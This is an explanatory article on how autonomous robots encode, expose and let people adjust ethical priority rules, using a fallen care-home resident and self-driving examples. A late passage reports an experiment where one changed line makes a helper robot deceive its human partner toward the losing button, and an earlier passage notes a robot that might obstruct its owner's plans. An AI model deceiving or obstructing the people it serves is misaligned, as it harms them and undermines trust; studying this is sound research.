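# Transparency and configurability of built-in ethical decision rules in autonomous robots

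## What are a robot's built-in ethical rules, and what does it mean to inspect or adjust them?

An autonomous robot chooses some of its own actions without a person directing each one. Care robots, household machines and self-driving cars all do this to some degree. Designers cannot list in advance every situation these machines will meet, so they build in ethical rules, which are stated conditions on the robot's behaviour that protect a value such as life, privacy or autonomy (a person's freedom to make their own decisions). When no available action satisfies every rule, the robot's priority ordering, which ranks the rules, determines which one prevails.

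Suppose a care robot works in the flat of an elderly woman. When it arrived, she agreed to let it remind her about meals and medicine, but refused to let it send video to anyone. One night it finds her on the bathroom floor, awake but not making sense. The robot contacts the nurse on duty, who asks for a picture to judge whether to send an ambulance. The robot has no instruction for a fall by someone who has refused video. If it sends the picture, it overrides a choice she made with a clear head and shows her to a stranger at a bad moment. If it doesn't, the nurse has to guess, and help may come late. The designers never thought about this situation, but the way the software ranks safety, privacy and autonomy largely determines whether the nurse gets the picture.

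Safety and privacy often conflict in the care of older people. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), a review, reports that older people value fall detection and check-in calls but resist constant recording. Several research groups have written rules for similar cases, and these rules would lead robots to act differently. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype home-care robot whose use cases include a fall. The robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but if the person does not assent, it may not call during those four minutes. The rule therefore puts autonomy first for that period. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) use a demonstration ordering that ranks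 avoiding serious harm above autonomy, and both above privacy. A robot that followed this ordering and predicted serious harm after a fall would call for help and send a picture. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) give nine rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. Under their rule on personal data, the robot shares training or medical data on request unless the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised. The rule has no exception for emergencies, so if a designer counted the picture as medical data, the robot would not send it without the patient's consent.

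Asking the people concerned does not produce a single ranking of values either. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), all the stakeholder groups put a resident's autonomy above care when she declines a therapy session after the robot's reminder. But when staff might be unable to find a resident afterwards, one answer was that safety comes first.

### Written and unwritten rankings

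The best-known written ordering of a robot's ethical rules is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect its own existence as long as this conflicts with neither of the other two. The exceptions set the order of priority, so anyone who reads the laws can see it. In the case of the fallen woman, her refusal counts as an order, which ranks below preventing harm, so the robot sends the picture to the nurse. The laws do not mention privacy, and a robot following them would protect it only if someone ordered it to.

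An ordering of rules can be easy to read and still be a bad one. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor notes that Asimov's First Law, applied thoroughly, might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or lead a robot assistant to obstruct its owner's plans because they involve some risk.

Moor classes Asimov's robots as explicit ethical agents, machines that hold general principles and work out what those principles require in a given situation, including when they conflict. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design but does not work out what they require. Moor's examples are a cash machine that pays the right amount and limits daily withdrawals, and an alarm that warns a pilot who is too near the ground. Even an explicit agent's principles could be impossible to look up, since Moor allows that it might acquire its ethics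 by training a neural network.

An implicit agent also has a ranking of values. When two values conflict, the machine's action favors one, and a consistent pattern in those choices is a ranking even if nobody wrote it down. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) makes this point about control laws, the formulas or programs that turn sensor readings into actions. An expert's hand-written rules, a conventional controller and a neural network each determine how a car trades lateness against the risk of an accident.

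Bontempi's simplest case is a car that must brake or keep going on uncertain evidence of a pedestrian. The software computes a score and brakes when the score reaches a threshold. With a low threshold the car brakes for plastic bags, and with a high one it misses people. Suppose the designers chose the threshold that minimises the average cost of both mistakes. At that point a tiny shift either way leaves the total unchanged, which gives

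cost of needless braking ÷ cost of a missed pedestrian = s × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of cases in which a pedestrian is present, and s is the gain in the detection rate per unit of increase in the false-alarm rate when the threshold drops slightly. In an invented example, if s is 0.1 and a pedestrian is present in 1% of cases, the threshold implies that one missed pedestrian is about 990 times as bad as one needless stop. If the same car, with its software and s unchanged, drives on a street where a pedestrian is present in 10% of cases, the ratio drops to 90. Bontempi gives the example of a car that learned to drive in the Arizona desert and now drives through central Naples, where a driver who accepts its style implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than the designers intended.

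An outsider can partly infer a hidden ranking from behaviour, and Bontempi recovered the cost ratios of 20 simulated agents this way. However, the method needs a set of cases labelled with the correct action, and it assumes that the threshold was optimal for somebody's costs. A badly tuned car would also yield a ratio, even though that ratio doesn't represent anyone's values.

Developers can build in a judgement about how serious different errors are without deliberately choosing one. Perception software often picks the most probable label for what the camera shows, which treats every mislabelling as equally bad. *What should AI see?* (2022) describes this default weighting as conflicting with common human intuition. Correcting it creates another problem, because a car that leans heavily towards seeing people brakes too often to be practical.

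Other designers set ethical priorities as numerical weights. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a driving system whose training reward gives a weight of 0.3 to a base safety term and 0.7 to a model of human annotators' preferences. Anyone with the document can see the two weights, but what the second term favours on a particular street depends on the trained model. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues argue in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) that leaving everything to learning still involves an ethical choice. Someone must select which features of the data the system uses, and a system that evaluates an action by its consequences rather than the motive behind it already reflects a position in moral philosophy.

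Large general-purpose models bring unwritten rankings like these into the home. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take in images and text and are increasingly used as planners for household robots. The models were tested on 8,707 generated household scenes, each with several reasonable actions that favour different values. When left to choose, they tended to pick actions that favoured safety or accommodated people's routines, and to pass over those that protected privacy. A care robot with such a planner would probably send the picture, but its owner would not find a rule in the software telling it to do so.

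### What there is to inspect, and for whom

Transparency is the degree to which a given person can find out what the rules are and which of them decided an action. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle, though their definitions vary. P7001 was a draft standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association. The final version, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues), came out in March 2022. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a particular person. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form that is meaningful to that person.

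Someone inspecting the robot may need to find out three things: its rules and their order, why it made a particular decision, and whether the order has changed. Before the fall, the woman's daughter might ask whether the robot would ever send video. Afterwards, she might ask why it did. If the care company moved privacy down the list a week earlier, she will not understand either answer until she learns about the change, when it was made and who made it. Drechsler and Plump suggest a versioned specification that keeps every revision of the ordering on record.

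Different people also need different information about a robot, and the user's needs are the most immediate. At the lowest level of P7001, the user gets a manual on how the robot behaves in different situations. Higher levels require the robot to answer "why did you just do that?" and then "what would you do if I fell down?" By asking the second question, the woman could learn the ranking before she falls, while she can still object to it.

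Bystanders need to know that the machine is a robot and what it records, but sometimes they should learn nothing more. *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (2024) describes a hypothetical resident whose shower is late because a neighbour has fallen, and who asks the robot which neighbour it was. The robot may well have the name, but it must not give it, because that would breach the neighbour's privacy.

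Engineers need to see the robot's inner workings to find and repair faults, and Charisi and colleagues insist that the technology should not be a black box to its own developers. A regulator or certification body wants evidence before the robot goes on sale. This evidence starts with a technical specification and a record of the maker's tests, and at higher levels extends to source code. For a learning system, it also includes where the training data came from.

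*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) works through a mock case in which Rose falls at home and is too weak to call out to her assistive robot if it is more than two metres away. A paramedic later sees the robot moving around the flat, apparently aimlessly. Its logs record its positions and actions over the previous 24 hours, with samples of its other inputs and outputs. Such logs show what a robot did, but P7001 assigns a higher level to logs that also record the reasons for its main decisions. Without those reasons, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a robot ranked privacy above safety or never registered the fall. P7001 also includes lawyers and expert witnesses as a further audience, who rely heavily on the investigators' findings.

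### Who can change what, and when

Configurability is the degree to which an authorised person can change the rules or their order without rebuilding the robot. The designer has the most power, deciding before sale which values the rules mention and which of them others can change later. An institution can adjust the rules at installation. Drechsler and Plump keep the table of rules separate from the program that compares actions, so a hospital that ranks privacy higher than the default does can edit the table without changing the program. Users can make adjustments during daily operation. Charisi and colleagues suggest that the user of a care robot might state a preference for more or less privacy, or pick from a few presets. They add that many users may simply keep the default, in which case the decision remains with whoever set it.

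Each of these powers has limits, or should have. In the late shower scenario, a caregiver can give the robot an urgent new task at any moment, but the task doesn't come with permission to name the person who fell. People also still disagree about who should hold these powers in a shared home.

Being able to read an ordering doesn't guarantee being able to change it. Charisi and colleagues expect that the ethics settings of driverless cars may be fixed, perhaps by law, while the person in the car still needs to understand how it would behave. A system can also be adjustable without being fully readable. If the pedestrian detector uses a neural network to produce its score, an engineer can change the threshold to shift the balance between missed people and needless stops, but no one can tell from reading the network why a particular shape scores high or low.

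An owner may be able to read and rewrite a robot's instructions at will, but the robot's planner may still not follow them. When Han and colleagues told their models to prioritize a value that went against the models' own tendencies, the models chose a wrong action about 80% of the time on average.

Formal verification is one way to check a robot's ethical rules. It checks mathematically whether a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows, while testing covers only a sample of cases. Charisi and colleagues consider full verification unrealistic for complete, complex robots and suggest applying it to core parts.

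Any such check depends on the world model, which is the robot's description of its situation and of what its actions will cause. The ethical rules operate only on that description. If the software classifies the woman on the bathroom floor as a person lying down to rest, it detects no danger to weigh against her privacy, and the robot keeps its camera closed. This can happen even when a proof correctly shows that the robot always ranks safety above privacy.

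## How can a priority ordering be written so that people can read and change it?

Designers write priority orderings in four main forms. A lexicographic ordering ranks the rules from top to bottom, and a lower rule counts only when the possible actions tie on every higher one. A weighted score assigns a numerical penalty to each rule violation and adds up the penalties, which means many small violations can outweigh a large one. A partial order ranks some pairs of rules and leaves others unranked. A default rule with hedge clauses states the robot's normal response to a situation, then uses "unless" clauses to list the exceptions in which a different response replaces it.

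The form of a priority ordering can change what the robot does even when everyone agrees on which value matters more. Suppose the care robot in the bathroom has two options and can estimate the risk of each, though in practice its estimates may be wrong. If it sends live video, the woman's risk of serious harm is 0.010, but the video breaches her privacy. If it sends a text alert, her risk is 0.011 and nobody sees her. The numbers are invented, but choices between a small gain in safety and a definite loss of privacy are fairly common.

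### Lexicographic orderings

With a lexicographic ordering that puts harm first, the robot sends the video. Since 0.010 is less than 0.011, it never gets to the privacy rule. It would do the same if the difference were one in a million. Many people who would rank preventing harm above privacy probably don't mean that so small a difference in harm should override privacy.

A ranked list is still the easiest form to read, because anyone who has it can tell which of two rules prevails without doing arithmetic. Edits are also predictable. Swapping two neighbouring rules changes which of two actions is preferred only if the actions tie on every higher rule and the swapped rules favour different actions.

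Drechsler and Plump's framework includes a small working example in the programming language C. Each entry in the example's table has a property (their word for an ethical rule), a priority number, and a mark that shows whether the rule is strict. The robot may not break a strict rule to satisfy other rules while an action that respects the strict rule is available. Their illustrative table follows.

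| Property | Priority |
|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 |
| Avoiding serious harm | 90 |
| Non-discrimination | strict |
| Respect for autonomy | 70 |
| Non-manipulation | 60 |
| Truthfulness | 50 |
| Privacy | 40 |
| Keeping commitments | 30 |

The program compares two actions, a and b, by first checking the strict rules. If only one of the actions violates a strict rule, that action loses. Otherwise the program counts violations at each priority level, starting from the top, and stops at the first level L where the counts differ:

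a is preferred to b if V(a, L) < V(b, L)

Here V(a, L) is the number of properties at level L that action a violates.

In the main example, an attacker asks where a person is. Telling the truth endangers the person's life, and giving false information violates truthfulness. The actions first differ at level 100, where the program chooses the lie. This exception follows from the priority order, since no entry in the table permits lying to save a life. The program can identify level 100 as decisive and still report the lie as a violation, so a reader can see both why it chose the lie and what that choice violated.

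The priority numbers only set the order of the rules, so a rule at 100 is not twice as important as a rule at 50. Raising privacy from 40 to 45 changes nothing, while raising it to 65 puts it above truthfulness and non-manipulation. If an editor sets it to exactly 50, privacy and truthfulness share a level, and an action that violates one ties at that level with an action that violates the other. The editor may have meant to make privacy slightly more important, but some decisions now depend on the lower-priority rule on commitments.

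The strict mark can mislead a reader more seriously. In the published code, non-discrimination has priority 80 and is marked strict, while protection of life has priority 100 and is not. Because the program checks strict rules first, a robot that had to choose between discriminating and endangering a life would endanger the life. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the mark with a much milder case, in which discriminating would avoid a minor inconvenience. The table contains all the information, but a reader has to know that the mark overrides the numbers.

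Violations in this framework are also yes-or-no, so the program can distinguish a risk of 0.010 from 0.011 only if the designers set the cut-off for "causes serious harm" between them. With a cut-off of 0.02 neither option violates the harm rule, and with 0.005 both do. In both cases the options tie on harm, and the program chooses the text alert because the woman refused video. So two robots with the same published ranking could act differently because of a cut-off that the ranking doesn't include.

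In an underdetermined case, the best available actions tie at every level of the ordering. The program reports the tie, and a higher layer of software can then ask a person, add a property or choose on non-ethical grounds. Drechsler and Plump argue that a hidden tie-breaker would give a false impression of ethical certainty. They also suggest reviewing these cases to find gaps in the rules. Some ties will come from crude rules rather than a real moral balance. For example, if the life rule records only whether an action endangers anyone, endangering one person ties with endangering ten.

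### Weighted scores

Now suppose the designers give serious harm a weight of 1000 and a privacy breach a weight of 5:

video: 1000 × 0.010 + 5 = 15

text alert: 1000 × 0.011 = 11

The robot sends the alert because it has the lower penalty. It would choose the video only if the harm weight exceeded 5000, because the alert's extra 0.001 of risk would then outweigh the breach of privacy.

Unlike a ranking, the weights give an exchange rate. Dividing 5 by 1000 shows that one privacy breach counts as much as a 0.005 increase in the risk of serious harm. But the reader has to do the division and know the units. A relative who saw 1000 next to 5 might reasonably assume that preventing harm would always take priority. The effects of an edit are also harder to limit. Raising the harm weight to 6000 changes both the decision about video and how the robot trades harm against every other value in the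 sum.

Weights can reproduce a strict ranking if violations are yes-or-no. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe an error score for *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for self-driving software. Each rule's weight is 2 raised to the number of rules below it. Four rules in a single line have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so violating the top rule adds more to the score than violating the other three together. This doesn't work with graded violations. In the bathroom case, the harm weight has to exceed 5 divided by the difference in risk, which means 5 million for a difference of one in a million. However large the weight, privacy will outweigh a small enough difference in risk.

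Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied weights to ordinary driving as well as emergencies. (The journal version followed in 2023.) Their planner generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each path creates for each road user. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner then computes

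risk cost = w₁ × B + w₂ × E + w₃ × M − w₁ × R

B is the average risk across road users. E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises paths that concentrate risk on one person. M is the worst possible harm, however unlikely. R discounts the risk to road users who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. The planner never discounts anyone's risk completely. In normal driving, it also adds terms for comfort and travel time.

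The planner checks each path against a limit on acceptable risk before it applies the weights. The car may take a path that exceeds the limit only if no acceptable path exists, and in that case the planner ignores comfort and travel time. If overtaking a group of cyclists is too risky, the car stays behind them however much time it loses. The planner therefore combines a ranking with a weighted score, and an inspector needs to see both.

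Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a planner that accounted only for the car's own risk. The highest risks to the car were similar under both planners, but the highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were lower under the ethical planner. They left out the responsibility discount because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

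Equal weights can favour one principle heavily. Suppose a car must choose between two paths with the same worst possible harm. On the first path, a cyclist bears a risk of 0.04 and the passenger none, so the average is 0.02 and the difference is 0.04. On the second, each bears 0.025, so the average is 0.025 and the difference is zero. With equal weights, the weighted sums, leaving out M, are 0.06 and 0.025, so the car takes the second path, which has more total risk. It would take the first only if the equality weight were less than an eighth of the weight on average risk.

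The worst-harm term causes a similar difficulty. It ignores probability, so it can be far larger than the other terms, and the planner shrinks it by raising it to an adjustable power. A possible harm of 0.5 contributes 0.5 if the power is 1 and about 0.03 if the power is 5. Changing only this power would reorder the car's priorities without changing any of the three weights.

The planner's designers did not recommend particular weights, and wanted a social consensus to settle them. A later paper, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), uses the same three cost terms, for average risk, equality and worst harm, to train a driving policy by trial and error. Its weights are just as easy to read, but editing them doesn't change a policy that has already been trained, so the developers would have to train it again.

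### Partial orders

People who write rules for robots may agree that safety comes first without agreeing on whether, say, protecting property matters more than protecting animals. Rulebooks let them leave such pairs of rules unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules, each with a score for how badly an outcome violates it, plus a ranking in which one rule can be above another, equal to it, or unranked against it. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher rule that x violates less.

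In one of the researchers' examples, a stopped vehicle blocks the lane. The car can wait behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer path. The top rule is against staying blocked, and the bottom rule favours short paths. Between them are two rules that are not ranked against each other, one for keeping in lane and one for keeping a safe distance from the obstacle. This rulebook ranks squeezing past and crossing above waiting, and the short crossing above the long one, but it does not rank squeezing past against crossing. Adding one priority settles that choice. When the researchers ranked lane keeping above distance, the planner kept the car in its lane, and when they reversed the two rules, the car crossed the boundary.

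When a rulebook ranks its rules in a partial order, an inspector can see which questions its writers settled and which they left open. Censi and colleagues prove that three changes to such a rulebook preserve every strict preference between outcomes that it already implies: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one (for example by a weighted sum), and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and let manufacturers extend it in these ways without reversing anything it had decided, whereas adding a rule higher up might reverse some of those decisions.

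The car still has to choose a path. At nuTonomy, developers settled the open questions until every rule had a place in a single ranking. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) also completes the ranking before computing what the car should do. The best choice under the completed ranking is always one of the best under the original. But an inspector can't tell from the published rulebook how the engineers ranked the pairs of rules it leaves open, so the completed ranking needs to be available too. Otherwise the car relies on the sort of hidden tie-breaker that Drechsler and Plump warn about.

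Even a complete ranking can have consequences that are hard to foresee. In another test, Censi and colleagues gave a car's planner false input that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards it. At its speed, the car needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the researchers ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. This ranking protected the company from liability but made the outcome somewhat less safe, even though a reader could take "avoid causing collisions" for a safety rule.

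At the time, nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. Later work also uses groups. *ScenicRules* contains a hierarchical rulebook of 19 driving objectives, and users can reorder its groups for different driving contexts. Chang and colleagues found that the rulebook agreed well with human judgements of driving.

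They also point out that the definition of a violation can matter as much as the ranking. By default, their rule on distance from other vehicles scores a drive by its closest approach, but an alternative version adds up all the violations. Suppose one car comes half a metre too close once, and another comes 20 centimetres too close five times. The second car does better under the default version but worse under the alternative, although the rule's name and place in the ranking are the same.

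### How big a difference should count

Designers can keep harm at the top and still stop a tiny difference in risk from deciding everything. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a threshold of acceptable risk. The planner compares only the excess:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

One solution is to treat all risks below a threshold as equal and let lower-priority rules decide between the actions. Another is to ignore small differences in risk between actions, however risky the actions are. Both settings might appear on a screen as "harm tolerance", but in the bathroom case they can lead to opposite choices.

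| Setting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|
| Harm first, every difference counts | Video |
| Weights of 1000 for harm and 5 for privacy | Text alert |
| Weights of 6000 for harm and 5 for privacy | Video |
| Harm first, differences up to 0.005 ignored | Text alert |
| Harm first, threshold of 0.005 | Video |
| Harm first, threshold of 0.012 | Text alert |

With a tolerance of 0.005 on differences, the gap of 0.001 is too small to count, so the robot chooses by privacy and sends the text alert. With a threshold of 0.005, the video is over the limit by 0.005 and the text alert by 0.006, and the robot sends the video because its excess is smaller.

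Ignoring small differences can also make preferences circular. Suppose on another night video carries a risk of 0.010, a single photograph 0.014 and a text alert 0.018. The photograph ranks above the video because their risks are close enough to tie and the photograph reveals less. The alert ranks above the photograph for the same reason. But the video ranks above the alert, because their risks are 0.008 apart, which is too far to tie, and the video's risk is lower. Wongpiromsarn proves that fixed thresholds never produce such a circle.

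Designers could avoid the circle by keeping only the options within 0.005 of the safest one and choosing the most private of those. The robot would then send the photograph. However, a failure in video streaming, which the robot wasn't going to use, would change that decision. The photograph would become the safest remaining option, the alert would be within 0.005 of it, and the robot would send the alert instead.

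Thresholds also produce unexpected results. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on a pavement. Avoiding a collision with them ranks above lane keeping, which ranks above traffic flow and comfort. The car can keep its speed, slow gently, brake to a stop, or move a metre sideways. Slowing gently raises the chance that someone steps into the road from 0.001 to 0.010, because a pedestrian may think the car is giving way.

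If the designers accept a collision probability of 0.001, the car keeps its speed. If they accept less, it brakes or moves sideways, depending on how much deviation from the lane they allow. If they judge risk by the worst case instead of by probability, and tolerate an impact at a little over 13 metres per second but not at 15, the car slows gently. The ranking is the same in every case, but each of the four actions is best under some setting. To predict what the car will do, people need to know the thresholds and the measure of risk as well as the ranking.

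### Default rules with hedge clauses

A SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule states what a robot should do in a particular situation, instead of ranking values in general. Philosophers, lawyers and care staff can write the rules in ordinary language, and engineers then translate them into a formal language. The simplest rules have a trigger and a response. For example, one rule from Calinescu and colleagues requires a home-care robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes rules as built from events, such as the alarm going off, and measures, which are data the robot can look up, such as the temperature of a room.

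De Sanctis and colleagues use a version of the syntax that is close to English:

```
SCOPE name
RULE identifier
IF condition THEN obligation
UNLESS condition IN WHICH CASE obligation
UNLESS condition IN WHICH CASE obligation
```

An optional scope limits the rule to a setting such as training time. A rule can have zero or more hedge clauses. An obligation can include a delay, or a deadline with a fallback if the robot misses it.

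Their rule for exercise sessions in a rehabilitation centre has three hedge clauses. If the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, with these exceptions:

1. unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages them;
2. unless it has already encouraged them, in which case it asks on its screen what they want to do;
3. unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

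If all three conditions hold, the robot calls the nurse. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, explain why the last clause wins. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she is not in Rome. It leaves open what she does if she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. The words "in which case" fill that gap, and the next "unless" makes an exception to whatever filled it. Each hedge clause is therefore an exception to the one before. With C₀ as the trigger, C₁ and C₂ as the conditions of two hedge clauses, and O₀, O₁ and O₂ as the matching obligations, the rule becomes

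- if C₀ and not C₁, then O₀
- if C₀ and C₁ and not C₂, then O₁
- if C₀ and C₁ and C₂, then O₂

Under this translation, the third clause of the exercise rule takes effect only if the first two conditions also hold, which a nurse reading the rule could easily miss. If a patient finishes every repetition but hurts a knee, the first condition isn't met, so the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this sequence so that the robot could tell low motivation from a physical problem before interrupting a session. They say that the robot's ordinary programming should handle severe problems. But the text of the rule, read in the usual way, suggests that any injury from the exercises brings a nurse.

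Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that the clauses could be grouped differently, so that each "unless" applies to everything before it. The injured patient would then get a nurse regardless of the repetitions. The rule is worded the same way under both readings, so an inspector has to know which one the software uses.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose replacing "unless". Their example is a robot that opens the curtains on request, but not if the user is undressed, except when the user is highly distressed. They rewrite this rule as a chain: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, leave them closed; otherwise, open them. The first condition that holds determines the action, so the reader can stop there. An exception added at the end of the chain applies only when every condition above it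 has failed, so editors used to "unless" clauses need to take care when adding one.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that one SLEEC rule can be worded in several logically equivalent ways, which complicates analysis. Translating the rules into a standard form without "unless" solves that problem for software. People may find the translated rules harder to follow, because in Troquard and colleagues' translation a rule's length can grow with the square of the original's.

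A rule written in plain words can also depend on numbers that the wording doesn't show. Assadi and Inverardi let the user score how far each kind of clothing counts as being dressed, and set the total needed. In their example, sleepwear scores 0.8, exactly the total required. If someone raised the requirement to 0.85 without editing the rule itself, the robot would treat a woman in a nightgown as undressed and refuse to open her curtains unless she was highly distressed.

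Hedge clauses are useful for finding out what the robot does in a particular situation, such as when a patient refuses to exercise. They are less useful for finding out how it ranks privacy in general. De Sanctis and colleagues mark each clause with the principles it serves or sacrifices, which helps. For example, asking the patient what they want serves autonomy and dignity but sacrifices the benefits of exercise. But the balance between principles can differ from rule to rule, and someone who wants more privacy everywhere has to edit every rule that affects it.

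Editing one rule can also permit more than intended. The same centre's rule on personal data has one hedge clause, which forbids sharing without consent and authorisation. If the centre wants the nurse to get a picture after a fall, it might add "unless the patient is in danger, in which case share the data". The new clause overrides all of the previous one, including the authorisation requirement, so the robot would send the picture not only to the nurse but to any visitor who asked for it while the patient was on the floor. To prevent this, the new clause must also require that the person asking is authorised.

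## How does a robot apply the ordering while it runs, and accept changes to it?

Once the rehabilitation centre has corrected its rule on personal data, the robot has to apply the new version while it moves around and deals with patients. Many designers use an ethics layer for this, a separate software component that uses the robot's ethical rules to compare or correct its proposed actions. The ordinary controller still plans routes, moves the arms and avoids obstacles.

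Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, describe the ordinary controller as having three levels. The top level sets a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level breaks the goal into tasks, such as opening the door, and the bottom level turns each task into movements. An ethics layer can check the robot's plans at any of these levels. Vanderelst and Winfield prefer a separate layer to spreading the ethical checks through the whole controller because engineers can test the layer on its own, reuse its structure on other machines, and switch to a different version for a different user or workplace.

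The separation is never complete, because the layer needs its own model of the controller to simulate what the robot will do. Engineers who update the controller may have to update that model too.

A separate layer also puts a lot of power into very little code. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested a helper robot in a game with two buttons, one of which wins. They gave the helper the answer but not its partner, a second robot standing in for a person. The helper's ethics layer predicted the result of each action it could take and gave the action a score, q. If h is the predicted result for the person and r is the result for the helper, one line of code determined how the helper behaved:

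- With q = h, it pointed out the winning button whenever the person headed for the other one.
- With q = r, it went to the winning button itself, whatever the person did.
- With q = −h, it directed the person to the losing button.

Nothing else in the code changed.

### Blocking proposed actions

The simplest ethics layer is a filter, which either allows a proposed action or stops it. An early example is the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech demonstrated in 2009 on simulated armed drones. Before a drone could fire, the governor checked a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and a single match stopped the attack. If nothing matched, the drone could fire only when its orders required it to attack that kind of target. Beyond filtering, the governor then searched for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to bystanders.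 In one simulated mission, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and it reported which prohibition had applied.

Each prohibition was a separate entry with a description in plain words and a mark that showed whether it was active. A filter can also rely on a learned model, which is much harder to read. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, describe one for a simulated robot arm. A language model reads a written description of the task and estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The filter then computes

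risk = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

If the risk reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. Uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of two probabilities (safe and unsafe), and variance measures how far apart the two probabilities are.

The three weights don't explain why the model classifies a particular task as unsafe. They can also be misleading, because the two probabilities are furthest apart when the model is most certain, so the variance term partly cancels the uncertainty term. The model classified about 73% of held-out descriptions correctly, but it classified 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions as acceptable. A list of prohibitions can also contain mistakes, but a reader can find and correct the faulty entry.

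Neither sort of filter helps when the controller fails to propose a necessary action. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue that a layer needs to do more than veto actions, because a robot can also let someone come to harm by doing nothing. Suppose the care robot's controller plans to keep tidying the kitchen while the woman lies on the bathroom floor. Tidying breaks no prohibition, so the filter allows it, and the robot doesn't call the nurse.

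### Ranking predicted outcomes

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a layer that takes inaction into account. Its consequence engine simulates each action open to the robot, including standing still, and predicts what will happen to the robot and to anyone nearby. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole. They score a safe outcome 0, a low-speed collision 4, and a fall into the hole 10.

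| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine picks the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. This is a lexicographic ordering with the person's safety above the robot's. Here the robot goes right and bumps into the person, which stops them from reaching the hole. A filter with a rule against collisions would have blocked the only action that helps.

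Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, and a virtual hole 60 centimetres across. The engine ran on a laptop. It ran every half second, and in that time could simulate about 30 possible actions, each for ten seconds ahead. An overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the researchers had programmed the map of the arena in advance.

When one e-puck stood in for a person, the ethical robot intercepted it in every run. When two e-pucks approached the hole together, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. In one of the failures, the engine ranked neither above the other, and the robot tried to save both and missed both. The ordering did not settle which to save, so success depended on small variations in where and when the robots started, which sometimes led the engine to detect danger to one e-puck slightly earlier.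 Choosing one at random and sticking with that choice would probably have saved more of them.

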